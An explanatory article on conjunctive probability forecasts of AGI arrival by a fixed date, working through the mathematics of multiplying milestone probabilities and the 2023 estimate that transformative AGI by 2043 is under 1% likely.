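# Multiplying the odds: conjunctive probability estimates of AGI by a fixed date

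## What a conjunctive estimate of AGI by a given year is

A conjunctive estimate is a probability that a forecaster reaches by listing the conditions an event requires, giving each condition a probability, and multiplying those probabilities. Some forecasters have used this method to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do, arrives by a fixed year. Each condition is called a milestone, and the period that ends on the fixed date is called the window.

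The method can give answers very far from those that informed people reach by judging the whole question at once. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, opened an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes. One of its two questions was how likely AGI was to be developed by January 1, 2043. The judges, a panel of Open Philanthropy employees, gave probabilities from about 10% to about 45% (Open Philanthropy, 2023). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry by an AI product director at the drug company GSK and a research engineer at OpenAI, multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. This is about a twenty-fifth of the judges' lowest probability and less than a hundredth of their highest.

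The 0.4% paper was not among the six winners chosen from the contest's 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023) wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that a different panel could reasonably have picked a different set, so the result is weak evidence against the paper. Understanding how a gap of that size can arise requires looking at what the multiplication computes.

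### The chain rule

The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all happen. The textbook chapter *Conditional Probability* gives the example of an invented town where 90% of students finish high school, 60% of high-school graduates complete college, and 20% of college graduates go on to an advanced degree. The share of students who do all three is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108, or 10.8%.

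The 60% in this example is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. The definition is P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the joint probability of two events, and one more step gives the chain rule for three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Written out in full, the right-hand side is P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)], which simplifies to the joint probability, P(A and B and C). The same pattern holds for any number of events, so in a list of ten, the last probability is conditional on the previous nine. A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent gets the same result whatever order the events are in, although some orders are easier to think about. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a few of their own conditions might be better placed elsewhere in the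 list.

Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. When all the events on a list are independent of one another, P(B given A) equals P(B), P(C given A and B) equals P(C), and the forecaster can multiply unconditional probabilities. Without independence, this shortcut fails. In the town, 54% of all students complete college and 10.8% get an advanced degree. Multiplying the unconditional shares gives 0.9 × 0.54 × 0.108, or about 5.2%, which is about half the true figure. The error comes from double counting, since the 54% already leaves out everyone who dropped out of high school and multiplying by 0.9 removes them again.

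The same mistake is easy to make with AGI. A forecaster estimating whether chip factories will multiply their output by 2043 will tend to picture today's world, but the estimate should assume that the algorithms already work and customers are desperate for chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 46% for a massive increase in chip and power production, and they say their unconditional figure would be substantially lower. Dependence can also lower a factor. They think war becomes more likely as AGI gets close, because a country about to lose its markets and military standing has more reason to attack. An unconditional figure for peace would therefore have made their total too high.

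### What the list must satisfy

The chain rule gives the chance that every milestone on a list happens. For this to be the chance of AGI as well, the milestones must be, in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's words, "necessary, and cumulatively sufficient". A milestone is necessary if AGI cannot arrive within the window without it. The milestones are cumulatively sufficient if meeting all of them guarantees that AGI arrives within the window. When both conditions hold, "every milestone is met" and "AGI arrives within the window" describe the same event, so they have the same probability.

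If the milestones are all necessary but not sufficient, their product is too high. In the advanced degree example, multiplying only the probabilities for high school and college would give 54%, five times the right answer, because it leaves out graduate school. An estimate for AGI that covered algorithms and chips but ignored the chance of governments halting the work would also be too high.

If some milestone is not necessary, the product is too low because it omits every case in which the final event happens without that milestone. A route to the final event that skips a listed milestone is called a disjunctive path. *Conditional Probability* gives another example, a course in which 70% of students pass the midterm and 80% of those pass the final, so 56% pass both. Of the 30% who fail the midterm, 40% pass the final anyway, which adds 12 percentage points and brings the share who pass the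 final to 68%. A forecaster who mistook the midterm for a requirement would have estimated 56%.

One identity covers both errors:

P(AGI) = P(list met) × P(AGI given list met) + P(list not met) × P(AGI given list not met)

A sufficient list makes P(AGI given list met) equal to 1, and a list of strictly necessary milestones makes P(AGI given list not met) equal to 0. Only then does the right-hand side shrink to the product alone. The zero deserves particular attention when the product is small. Take a list that comes to 0.4%, and suppose there is a 2% chance of AGI arriving in some way the list rules out. The total is 0.4% + 99.6% × 2%, or about 2.4%, six times the product. Had the list come to 40%, the same 2% would have added barely more than one point. So the lower a conjunctive estimate is, the more it depends on the claim that no milestone can be skipped. (A list can of course be incomplete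 and contain a needless milestone as well, in which case the product is neither a ceiling nor a floor.)

Some forecasters multiply the probabilities of premises without claiming that each one is strictly necessary. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) multiplies conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of a different event, a catastrophe by 2070 in which AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith called estimates built on his premises lower bounds, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false. For example, one premise is that there will be strong incentives to build a certain kind of capable, planning system, but people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity. He kept the premises because learning that one was false would have left him much less worried. This looser standard works as long as the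 forecaster reports the result as a lower bound.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they chose steps generic enough to fit any algorithm or design, and that their one opinionated assumption is that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductors powered by electricity. Critics doubt that such lists avoid the errors that make the product of many probabilities too low, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI theorist, has named the "multiple-stage fallacy".

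### The definition and the deadline

Conditions are necessary or sufficient only for a particular event, so the estimate depends on exactly how AGI is defined. The contest asked about AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this transformative AGI. They put human cost at $25 an hour and took the definition to require that the systems be at work on a large scale before the deadline.

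That is a demanding target. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not meet it if it needed outsized computing resources to run. Neither would robots that could do most manual work but cost more than the wages of the people they might replace. Each requirement in the definition adds a milestone to the list. "Nearly all tasks" requires cheap, capable robots, the cost limit requires efficient computation, and deployment at scale requires chip factories and power plants. A forecaster who cares only about desk work can remove the robot milestone, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 60%, and this raises the overall probability by two-thirds.

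Other forecasts define "AGI" differently, so comparing their numbers is risky. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, concerns AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a list of steps required for it would not include a robot milestone. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong measured record in forecasting tournaments) expected such AI in 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

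Wording alone can also shift answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for full automation of labor it was 2116. The question about full automation asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which concerns feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, instead describes full automation as a target that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues called the gap of about 70 years surprising and discussed it as a framing effect, which would mean that much of it came from how the questions were worded. A list of milestones offers some protection,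 since anyone can check which demands are on it.

The deadline affects every probability in the estimate. A milestone that will probably happen someday may be unlikely within twenty years, and when a shorter window lowers the probability of each milestone, the reductions multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ran the same framework for 2100 and got 41%, about a hundred times their figure for 2043. Their probability for the growth of chip and power production rose from 46% to 99%. They dropped the requirement that AGI learn faster than humans, which it would have to do to master most jobs by 2043, because an AGI invented in 2060 could learn at a human pace and still be ready by 2100. They also raised the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90%, because a longer window has room for more wars but also for decades of recovery.

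Even if every milestone has the same 2043 deadline, the chance of meeting the later ones depends on when the earlier ones are met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a scenario in which cheap AGI arrives too close to the deadline for a trillion-dollar expansion of chip production. A breakthrough in 2030 and one in December 2042 would both satisfy the milestone for algorithms, but the later date would leave much less chance of meeting the remaining milestones. The probabilities assigned to those milestones therefore have to average over the possible dates of the earlier ones.

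### Why forecasters decompose the question

One reason to break the question into parts, despite the many ways this can go wrong, is that direct judgements like those of the contest's judges are hard to argue about. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. If one of them says 0.4% and another says 10%, the totals alone don't show where they disagree. Once both have filled in the same list, they can trace the 25-fold difference to particular lines. Perhaps one gives an 80% chance that computation will become cheap enough and the other gives 16%. That accounts for a factor of five, so they know to discuss hardware.

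Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hoped their framework would serve as a bridge of this kind, and they published a calculator for readers who disagree with them. Readers who think a milestone is unnecessary can set its probability to 100%. Those who think several milestones will be either all met or all missed can keep the estimate for the least likely one and set the rest to 100%. Readers can also add any requirement missing from the list. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, recommends the exercise in general, arguing that correcting someone else's flawed model is much easier than producing one's own. Carlsmith likewise offered his probabilities partly to make disagreement productive, while asking readers to treat them as very tentative. The exercise requires some initial agreement, because a critic who thinks the list divides the problem in the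 wrong way cannot express that by changing its numbers.

The other reason is that intuition may overlook requirements. Someone who imagines AGI in 2043 may picture the software and forget the power plants. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present their method as a remedy and report that it corrected their own intuition. They had suspected a total below 10% and were surprised to get a small fraction of one percent. They may have been surprised because their intuition had missed some requirements, or because each of the ten probabilities was a little too low.

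Carlsmith saw this difficulty in his own work. He worried that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. He also noted that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions must hold, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better. As a partial check, he added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises.

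## How the total depends on the number of milestones and on how they are related

How much Carlsmith's worry about extra premises matters depends on how fast the product of the probabilities shrinks as milestones are added, and on how the milestones are related. In simple cases, we can calculate both effects exactly.

### The number of milestones

If a forecaster gives each of n milestones the same probability p, conditional on the earlier ones, the total is pⁿ.

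| Probability of each milestone | 3 milestones | 5 milestones | 10 milestones | 20 milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |

Ten independent milestones that each have a 90% chance, which many people would call "very likely", have only about one chance in three of all happening. On average, one of the ten will fail, and the total is the chance that none do. When the individual chances of failure are small, the total depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures. Twenty milestones at 95% also have one failure on average, and their total is 35.8%, almost the same as for ten at 90%.

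Running the calculation backwards gives the average probability a list needs to reach a given total. Ten milestones must average 79% for a total of 10%, the lowest probability among the contest's judges, and 93% for a total of 50%. With twenty milestones, the required averages are 89% and 97%. The average here is the geometric mean, the number that could replace every probability on the list without changing the product. Low entries reduce it more than they reduce an ordinary average. The ten probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied have an ordinary average of 64% but a geometric mean of 58%, mainly because one of them is 16%. Ten milestones all set at the ordinary average would have given a total of 1.1% instead of 0.4%.

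Small errors multiply in the same way. If the right probability for each of ten milestones is 80% and a forecaster says 72%, a tenth too low, the total comes out at 3.7% instead of 10.7%. Whatever the true probabilities are, setting all ten a tenth too low reduces the total to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its true value. Errors in both directions mostly cancel out. With five probabilities a tenth too high and five a tenth too low, the total is still 95% of its true value. A forecaster can therefore be fairly careless about individual milestones and still get a decent total, as long as the errors are not mostly in the same direction.

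An error of a given size in percentage points changes the total most when it is in the estimate for the least likely milestone. Raising an estimate from 16% to 21% increases the total by 31%, while raising one from 95% to 100% increases it by about 5%.

### Splitting a milestone

When a forecaster adds a missing requirement to the list, the total should fall. Splitting one milestone into two also makes the list longer, but the event is the same as before, so the total should not change.

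Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's robot milestone, at 60%, covers both inventing cheap, capable robots and producing them at scale. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the 60% but splits the milestone into these two parts, and gives the invention a 75% chance. The chance of scaling up production, given the invention, must then be 80%, because 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. If the forecaster instead judges each part afresh and gives both 60%, the milestone's probability drops to 36% and the total for the whole list falls by 40%, even though the same things have to happen.

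When a milestone is split into smaller parts, each part needs a higher probability than the whole. To keep the total at 60%, each part needs a probability of 77% if there are two equal parts, 88% if there are four and 95% if there are ten. A consistent forecaster who splits milestones therefore raises the probability of each one as the list grows, moving down the table above as well as across it.

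People may not do this. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a post that sets out Yudkowsky's case, argues in part that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero. This works even if the readers supply the numbers. An Alignment Forum page, *multiple stage fallacy*, adds that someone can break almost any proposition into stages if they think about it for long enough.

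The pull towards the middle need not be strong. Take an event with a true probability of 50% and cut it into equal parts. Suppose the forecaster knows the right conditional probability for every part, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 50%, so that a part worth 93% gets 89%. This is how the total changes with the number of parts:

| Number of parts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
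| Estimated total | 50% | 47% | 40% | 31% | 19% | 4% |

The true answer is 50% in every column. A total that keeps falling as milestones are split into smaller ones is a sign that the forecaster is giving each a similar middling probability, however small it is. Forecasters can check for this by merging neighbouring milestones, estimating the shorter list from scratch and comparing the totals.

When the individual probabilities are adjusted for the number of milestones, that number can have a surprisingly small effect on the total. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson estimated the probability by 2036 of AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. His basic model treats AGI as a single goal with a small chance of success in 1956, the first year of effort, and a smaller chance after each year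 of failure. He then tried versions in which AGI needs two or a hundred independent achievements. To keep the comparison fair, he set each achievement's chances so that the probability of AGI within the first 100 years stayed the same.

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 for the single goal, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.2%. It rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because Davidson held the 100-year total fixed. A hundred independent achievements are very unlikely to all arrive in the first few decades, so the probability lost from those decades must fall in later ones. Someone who thinks that a hundred requirements make AGI harder overall would have to lower the 100-year total too. Davidson also assumed only that at least one achievement was still missing in 2020, and he notes that knowing several were missing might have lowered the estimate.

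### Dependence between milestones

Everything so far has used conditional probabilities, for which multiplication is exact. A forecaster who has only the separate, unconditional probabilities knows much less than it may seem. Without any information about how n events are related, the most that follows is a range:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The upper limit holds because the chance that all ten milestones happen cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. The lower limit follows from the chances of failure. The chance that at least one milestone fails is greatest when no two ever fail together, in which case it equals the sum of the separate chances of failure. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the expression on the left. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) attributes this lower limit to a 1935 paper by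 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, and *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves that both limits also hold for events that each have their own condition.

If two milestones each have a 60% chance, the probability of reaching both can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and it is 36% if they are independent. With ten such milestones, the probability of reaching all of them can be anywhere from 0% to 60%, and independence gives 0.6%, close to the bottom of the range. No one can narrow either range without further information, because each end is possible under some pattern of dependence.

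The lower limit is often useless because, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out in studying chains of AI agents in which every agent must do its part, it is zero whenever the average probability is 1 − 1/n or less. For ten milestones, this means an average of 90% or less. If each milestone has a probability of 95%, the total must lie between 50% and 95%, and it is 60% if the milestones are independent. If the ten numbers behind the 0.4% estimate were unconditional, they would be compatible with any total from 0% to 16%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant them as conditional, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how well they did the conditioning.

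Milestones can be independent in every pair and still be related as a group, so checking them two at a time isn't enough to justify multiplying. Two fair coin tosses give an example with three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins land differently. Each event has a probability of 50%, and any two are independent. Multiplying gives 12.5% for all three, but they can never all happen, because two coins that both land heads have landed the same way. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* shows how little pairwise independence guarantees in general. For ten equally likely milestones, it raises the lower limit on the probability that all of them happen above zero only when each has a probability of more than 89%, compared with 90% when nothing is known about the pairs. Pairwise independence tightens the upper limit more. The probability that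 ten milestones at 60% all happen can't exceed the probability that any two of them do, which is 36% under pairwise independence.

The product of the milestones' probabilities can be too high or too low, depending on how the milestones are related. For two events, the true joint probability minus the product of their individual probabilities equals their covariance, which measures how far they tend to happen together. If they tend to happen together, the product is too low.

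Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a large gap of this kind in an experiment with 18,000 tasks, each passed from one AI agent to another. When both agents were copies of the same language model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one failed. The paper gives a success rate of 61% for agents that share a model. If that rate applied to both copies, both would succeed on about 59% of tasks, whereas multiplying their success rates gives 37%. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association significantly, as expected if the shared model was a common cause of the failures.

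An extreme case is a jar of jelly beans that are all the same colour, equally likely to be red, green or blue. Any given bean has a one in three chance of being blue. Multiplying that chance across ten beans gives 1 in 59,049. But if the first bean is blue, the other nine must be too, so the chance that all ten are blue is one in three, which is the upper limit of the range.

AGI milestones are presumably somewhere between the jar and full independence. Suppose the world is either easy or hard for AI developers, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. In an easy world each of ten milestones has a 90% chance, in a hard world each has a 30% chance, and within either world the milestones are independent. The overall probability of each milestone is the average, 60%. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.6%. The true joint probability is the average of the totals in the two worlds:

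½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ = ½ × 34.87% + ½ × 0.0006% = 17.4%

That is 29 times the independent product. Nearly all of it comes from the easy world, since ten successes in a hard world are almost impossible. The chain rule gives the same 17.4% if the forecaster updates after each success. The chance of an easy world starts at 50%. The probability that the world is easy and the first milestone succeeds is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that the world is hard and it succeeds is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After one success, the chance of an easy world is therefore 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. The second milestone then has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which also happens to be 75%.

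| Milestone | Chance that the world is easy, given the earlier successes | Conditional probability of this milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 60% |
| 2nd | 75% | 75% |
| 3rd | 90% | 84% |
| 4th | 96% | 88% |
| 5th | 99% | 89% |

From the sixth milestone on, the conditional probability is within half a percentage point of 90%. A forecaster who adjusts in the right direction but too little, giving 60% for the first milestone and 70% for each of the other nine, gets a total of 2.4%, about a seventh of the true value. The error from assuming independence also grows with the number of milestones. For twenty milestones, the true figure is 6.1%, more than 1,600 times the independent product.

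In AI forecasting, the amount of computation AGI needs could be the unknown that separates easy worlds from hard ones. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's framework, it affects both whether an AGI can run for less than $25 an hour and whether enough chips can be produced, which they think would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. So learning that the first milestone had been met should make a forecaster more hopeful about the second. Davidson's model of several achievements excludes this kind of learning by assuming that solving two problems easily is no evidence about the third. He calls the assumption "fairly unrealistic", but thinks the model is still useful if at least two of the achievements are roughly independent.

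### Milestones in parallel and in sequence

A deadline also links milestones that must be reached in sequence, because a delay in one leaves less time for the rest. Suppose each milestone takes 5 years on average once work on it begins, and that the waiting time is exponential, meaning the chance of success in any given month is the same however long people have been trying. The chance that a single milestone arrives within a 20-year window is then 1 − e^(−20/5), or 98.2%.

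If people can work on n independent milestones in parallel, all starting at once, the chance that every one arrives in time is 0.982ⁿ. For ten it is 83%. In sequence, the milestones arrive one after another at an average rate of one every 5 years, so the number completed in 20 years follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for a count of random arrivals) with an average of 4. The chance of completing at least n is

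P(n steps in time T) = 1 − e^(−T/m) × [1 + (T/m) + (T/m)²/2! + … + (T/m)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!]

where m is the mean time per step. For ten steps, T = 20 and m = 5, this is 0.8%.

| Number of milestones | In parallel, 20 years | In sequence, 20 years | In sequence, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 76% | 99% |
| 4 | 93% | 57% | 96% |
| 5 | 91% | 37% | 90% |
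| 6 | 90% | 21% | 81% |
| 7 | 88% | 11% | 69% |
| 8 | 86% | 5% | 55% |
| 9 | 85% | 2% | 41% |
| 10 | 83% | 0.8% | 28% |

Ten steps in sequence take 50 years on average, so finishing in 20 would require many of them to go unusually fast. If the steps run in parallel, the last of the ten finishes in under 15 years on average.

The conditional probabilities fall along the sequence, whereas in the two-world example they rise. Given that the earlier steps have all arrived in time, the second step has a 93% chance of making the deadline, the fifth has 66% and the tenth only 38%, because by then there is usually little time left. A forecaster who treats each step as though it had the full 20 years would give each one 98% and get a total of 83%, about a hundred times too high. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives a total that is far too low. The tenth step cannot arrive without the other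 nine, so its unconditional chance of arriving by the deadline, 0.8%, already accounts for them. Multiplying it by their unconditional probabilities gives about 3 in 100 million.

Project managers call a similar problem "merge bias", the extra risk of delay when several strands of work have to come together. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) scheduling guidance, gives the example of a building project whose electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and with a third test at 60%, the chance that all three do is 22%. GAO's scheduling guidance also describes a US Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 strands of work leading into it. If the strands were independent and equally risky, each would need a 98.8% chance of being on time to give the milestone an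 even chance. GAO's *Path Convergence* advises managers to ask whether so many predecessors are needed, much as a forecaster might ask whether each AGI milestone is necessary.

So working in parallel helps only if each strand has time to spare. *Scheduling under Uncertainty* gives an example in which no strand does. Each of n independent jobs takes between 0 and 2 units of time, with all durations equally likely, and a planner who uses the average duration schedules the project to finish at time 1. Each job has a 50% chance of finishing by then, but the chance that all of them do is only 6% with four jobs and 0.4% with eight. Planners have made this mistake with real projects. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* examined a project planned with PERT, a widely used method that estimates the finishing date from the longest path through the schedule. By PERT's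 calculation, the manager's chances of finishing on time were very good, when they were in fact very poor. The study traces large errors of this kind to parallel paths of similar length and uncertain duration.

The literature on sequences comes from research on the evolution of intelligent life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that human evolution had depended on one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time a planet stays habitable. Whether a step is hard depends on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares such a step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with a dozen.

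Carter showed that the chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Doubling the window doubles the chance of completing one hard step but multiplies the chance of completing ten by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The steps in the table above are too quick to count as hard, since each takes a quarter of the window on average. Doubling their window to 40 years multiplies the chance of completing ten by only 35. The tⁿ rule holds whether or not the steps must come in a fixed order, but requiring an order lowers the chance. Three hard steps that must come in one particular order are about a sixth as likely to be completed as three that can come in any order, because only one of the six possible orders counts. For ten steps the fraction is 1 in 3.6 million.

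The best evidence for the rule comes from medicine. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) recounts that researchers introduced the same model in 1953 to explain cancer, which appears when a single cell has collected enough rare mutations. Human cancers typically need six or seven, and data on the timing of cancer have confirmed the power law.

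Hanson and colleagues also extend the model to other kinds of steps, which resemble items on AGI lists more closely than evolutionary accidents do. A "try-once" step succeeds or fails immediately. It multiplies the total by a constant but doesn't change how the total depends on the length of the window. A fixed delay, such as the time needed to build a chip factory, shortens the window for everything else. In the example with 5-year steps, five in sequence have a 37% chance of fitting into 20 years. If construction takes up the last 5 years, the chance falls to 18%.

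Carter showed that in the rare cases where a chain of hard steps finishes in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, however much they differ in difficulty. Four hard steps that all fit into 20 years would arrive about 4 years apart, even if one of them would normally take a century and another a millennium. Forecasters looking back on a completed sequence therefore cannot tell from the intervals which steps were hardest.

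The hard-steps model assumes that the steps' waiting times are independent, and critics have challenged this in ways that also apply to lists of AGI milestones. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) argues that if the difficulty of evolutionary steps varies from planet to planet, intelligent life will mostly appear where the steps happen to be easy, because that is likelier than a long run of luck on an average planet. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. On their account, complex cells, animals and humans could each appear only once the Earth's surface could support them, and the slow pace of geological change explains why humans appeared so late. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it. Both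 models fit a record in which a few important steps are spread over billions of years, but they imply very different probabilities that intelligent life would evolve.

The same uncertainty can greatly raise the 0.8% chance of finishing ten steps in sequence within 20 years. That figure assumes a known average of 5 years per step. Suppose instead that the average is either 2 years or 8, with equal probability, and is the same for all ten steps. The expected time per step is still 5 years, but the chance of finishing is 54% if the average is 2 years and about 0.03% if it is 8. The overall chance is therefore 27%, more than thirty times the original estimate. For ten steps in parallel, the same change lowers the chance from 83% to 71%, because the steps have time to spare at a 5-year average and less of it at an 8-year average.

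## The 2023 estimate of 0.4% by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders faced both complications, since several of their ten milestones depend on how much computation AGI needs and all of them must occur within twenty years. They built small numerical models for two milestones, the cost of running an AGI and the supply of chips and power. The other eight probabilities are judgements, supported in places by historical rates.

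### The forecasters and their target

Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics from the University of Michigan and had worked in GSK's AI department for five years when the paper came out. Ted Sanders, the OpenAI engineer, has a doctorate in applied physics from Stanford, where he studied possible successors to the silicon transistor. He later advised the heads of semiconductor companies on research and supply chains.

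Sanders and Allyn-Feuer both list past forecasts and warn that credentials do not guarantee accuracy. Sanders's record is the stronger evidence because tournament organisers scored his forecasts. He finished 15th of about 10,000 in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament, and first of about 1,000 people forecasting US economic output on the prediction market Hypermind in 2014. Allyn-Feuer chose his own examples. In January 2020 he wrote that the new coronavirus in Wuhan had a significant chance of killing tens of millions of people, and in 2016 he predicted that driverless cars would not be on sale or close to it by 2021. He says some of his other predictions turned out worse. Neither record includes a twenty-year forecast whose end date has passed.

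The 2023 estimate applies the contest's definition of AGI literally, although the organisers had something looser in mind. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely" and explained that their real interest was the threat that advanced AI might pose. An AI could pose such a threat without being cheap or having a body.

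### The ten factors

Each probability below assumes that everything higher in the table has happened or is on course to happen. The last column gives the running product of the probabilities.

| Event | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
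| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

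### Algorithms and learning

The 60% for algorithms is the chance that by 2043 someone has software that can learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought progress was promising and expected AI to help with the research. But they also argued that twenty years is short, that easier problems such as driving were taking longer than expected, and that AI researchers have often been too confident about how fast their field would move.

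How much AI speeds up its own development matters a great deal here. Sanders expected an acceleration similar to the one that better software tools had already produced. He reasoned that research needs computing power and money as well as labour, so cheap labour soon runs into other limits. For example, if output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and capital, quadrupling labour alone only doubles output. He also believed that a programmer in 2023 was already several times as productive as one in the 1990s, though he called this "an unsubstantiated guess". A forecaster who expects AI to take over most of the research would give a higher probability for the algorithms, and probably for several later milestones too.

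The 40% for learning concerns how quickly an AGI would master particular jobs. People need years of experience to become good surgeons or chief executives. If AGIs learned at that pace, systems built on algorithms invented in the late 2030s would still be in training in 2043.

Sanders accepted that an AGI could very quickly pick up whatever it can learn by reading, thinking or simulation. He doubted that it could learn as quickly when a skill depends on real-world feedback, which can be expensive, rare or slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned fast because a computer can simulate a board game exactly and work out who has won. Traffic simulations are imperfect, so developers of self-driving cars send out fleets to cover millions of miles. According to Sanders, the repeated cycle of deploying a system, gathering data and retraining it slows learning much more than any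 individual training run does.

A thousand copies of an AGI could get around this by working as managers in a thousand companies and pooling their experience, or a single copy could practise negotiating with simulated customers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted these possibilities in favour of fast learning but still thought it more likely than not that the problem would remain unsolved in 2043.

### The cost of running an AGI

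The 16% has the largest effect on the total. It starts from an estimate of the human brain's computation, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between nerve cells), that is about a million operations per second for each synapse.

An AGI might need far more computation than a brain if an early design is very inefficient, or far less if engineers find shortcuts that did not evolve in brains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore used an 80% range that extends four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in each direction, from about 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second. They expected hardware to become about a hundred times as cost-effective by 2043.

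In 2023 a leading AI chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and rented for a few dollars an hour, so $25 an hour paid for roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second. With the assumed hundredfold improvement, $25 an hour would pay for about 10¹⁸. An AGI that needed 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, the middle of the range for the brain, would cost about $7,500 an hour. To meet the target of $25 an hour, it would have to run on about one three-hundredth of that computation.

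To turn this into a probability, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a grid of possible computing needs and hardware costs. Each cell has a probability and an hourly cost. Their estimate of the chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of the cells that cost less than $25 an hour, which is 16%.

That sum leaves out the cells that cost exactly $25. Such ties are common in a grid of round numbers, and including them raises the factor to about 25% and the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.6%. They should probably count, since the contest's wording is "at roughly human cost or less". A smooth distribution avoids ties. If the AGI's computing needs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 3 × 10²⁰ with 80% of the probability within four orders of magnitude of the centre, the chance that 10¹⁸ is enough is 21%.

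On the same curve, the chance would be about 7% with no improvement in hardware after 2023. With the hundredfold improvement but half the uncertainty, two orders of magnitude in each direction, it would be about 5%. The wide range therefore raises the probability, because an AGI would be much too expensive on the central estimate and affordable only if that estimate were far too high.

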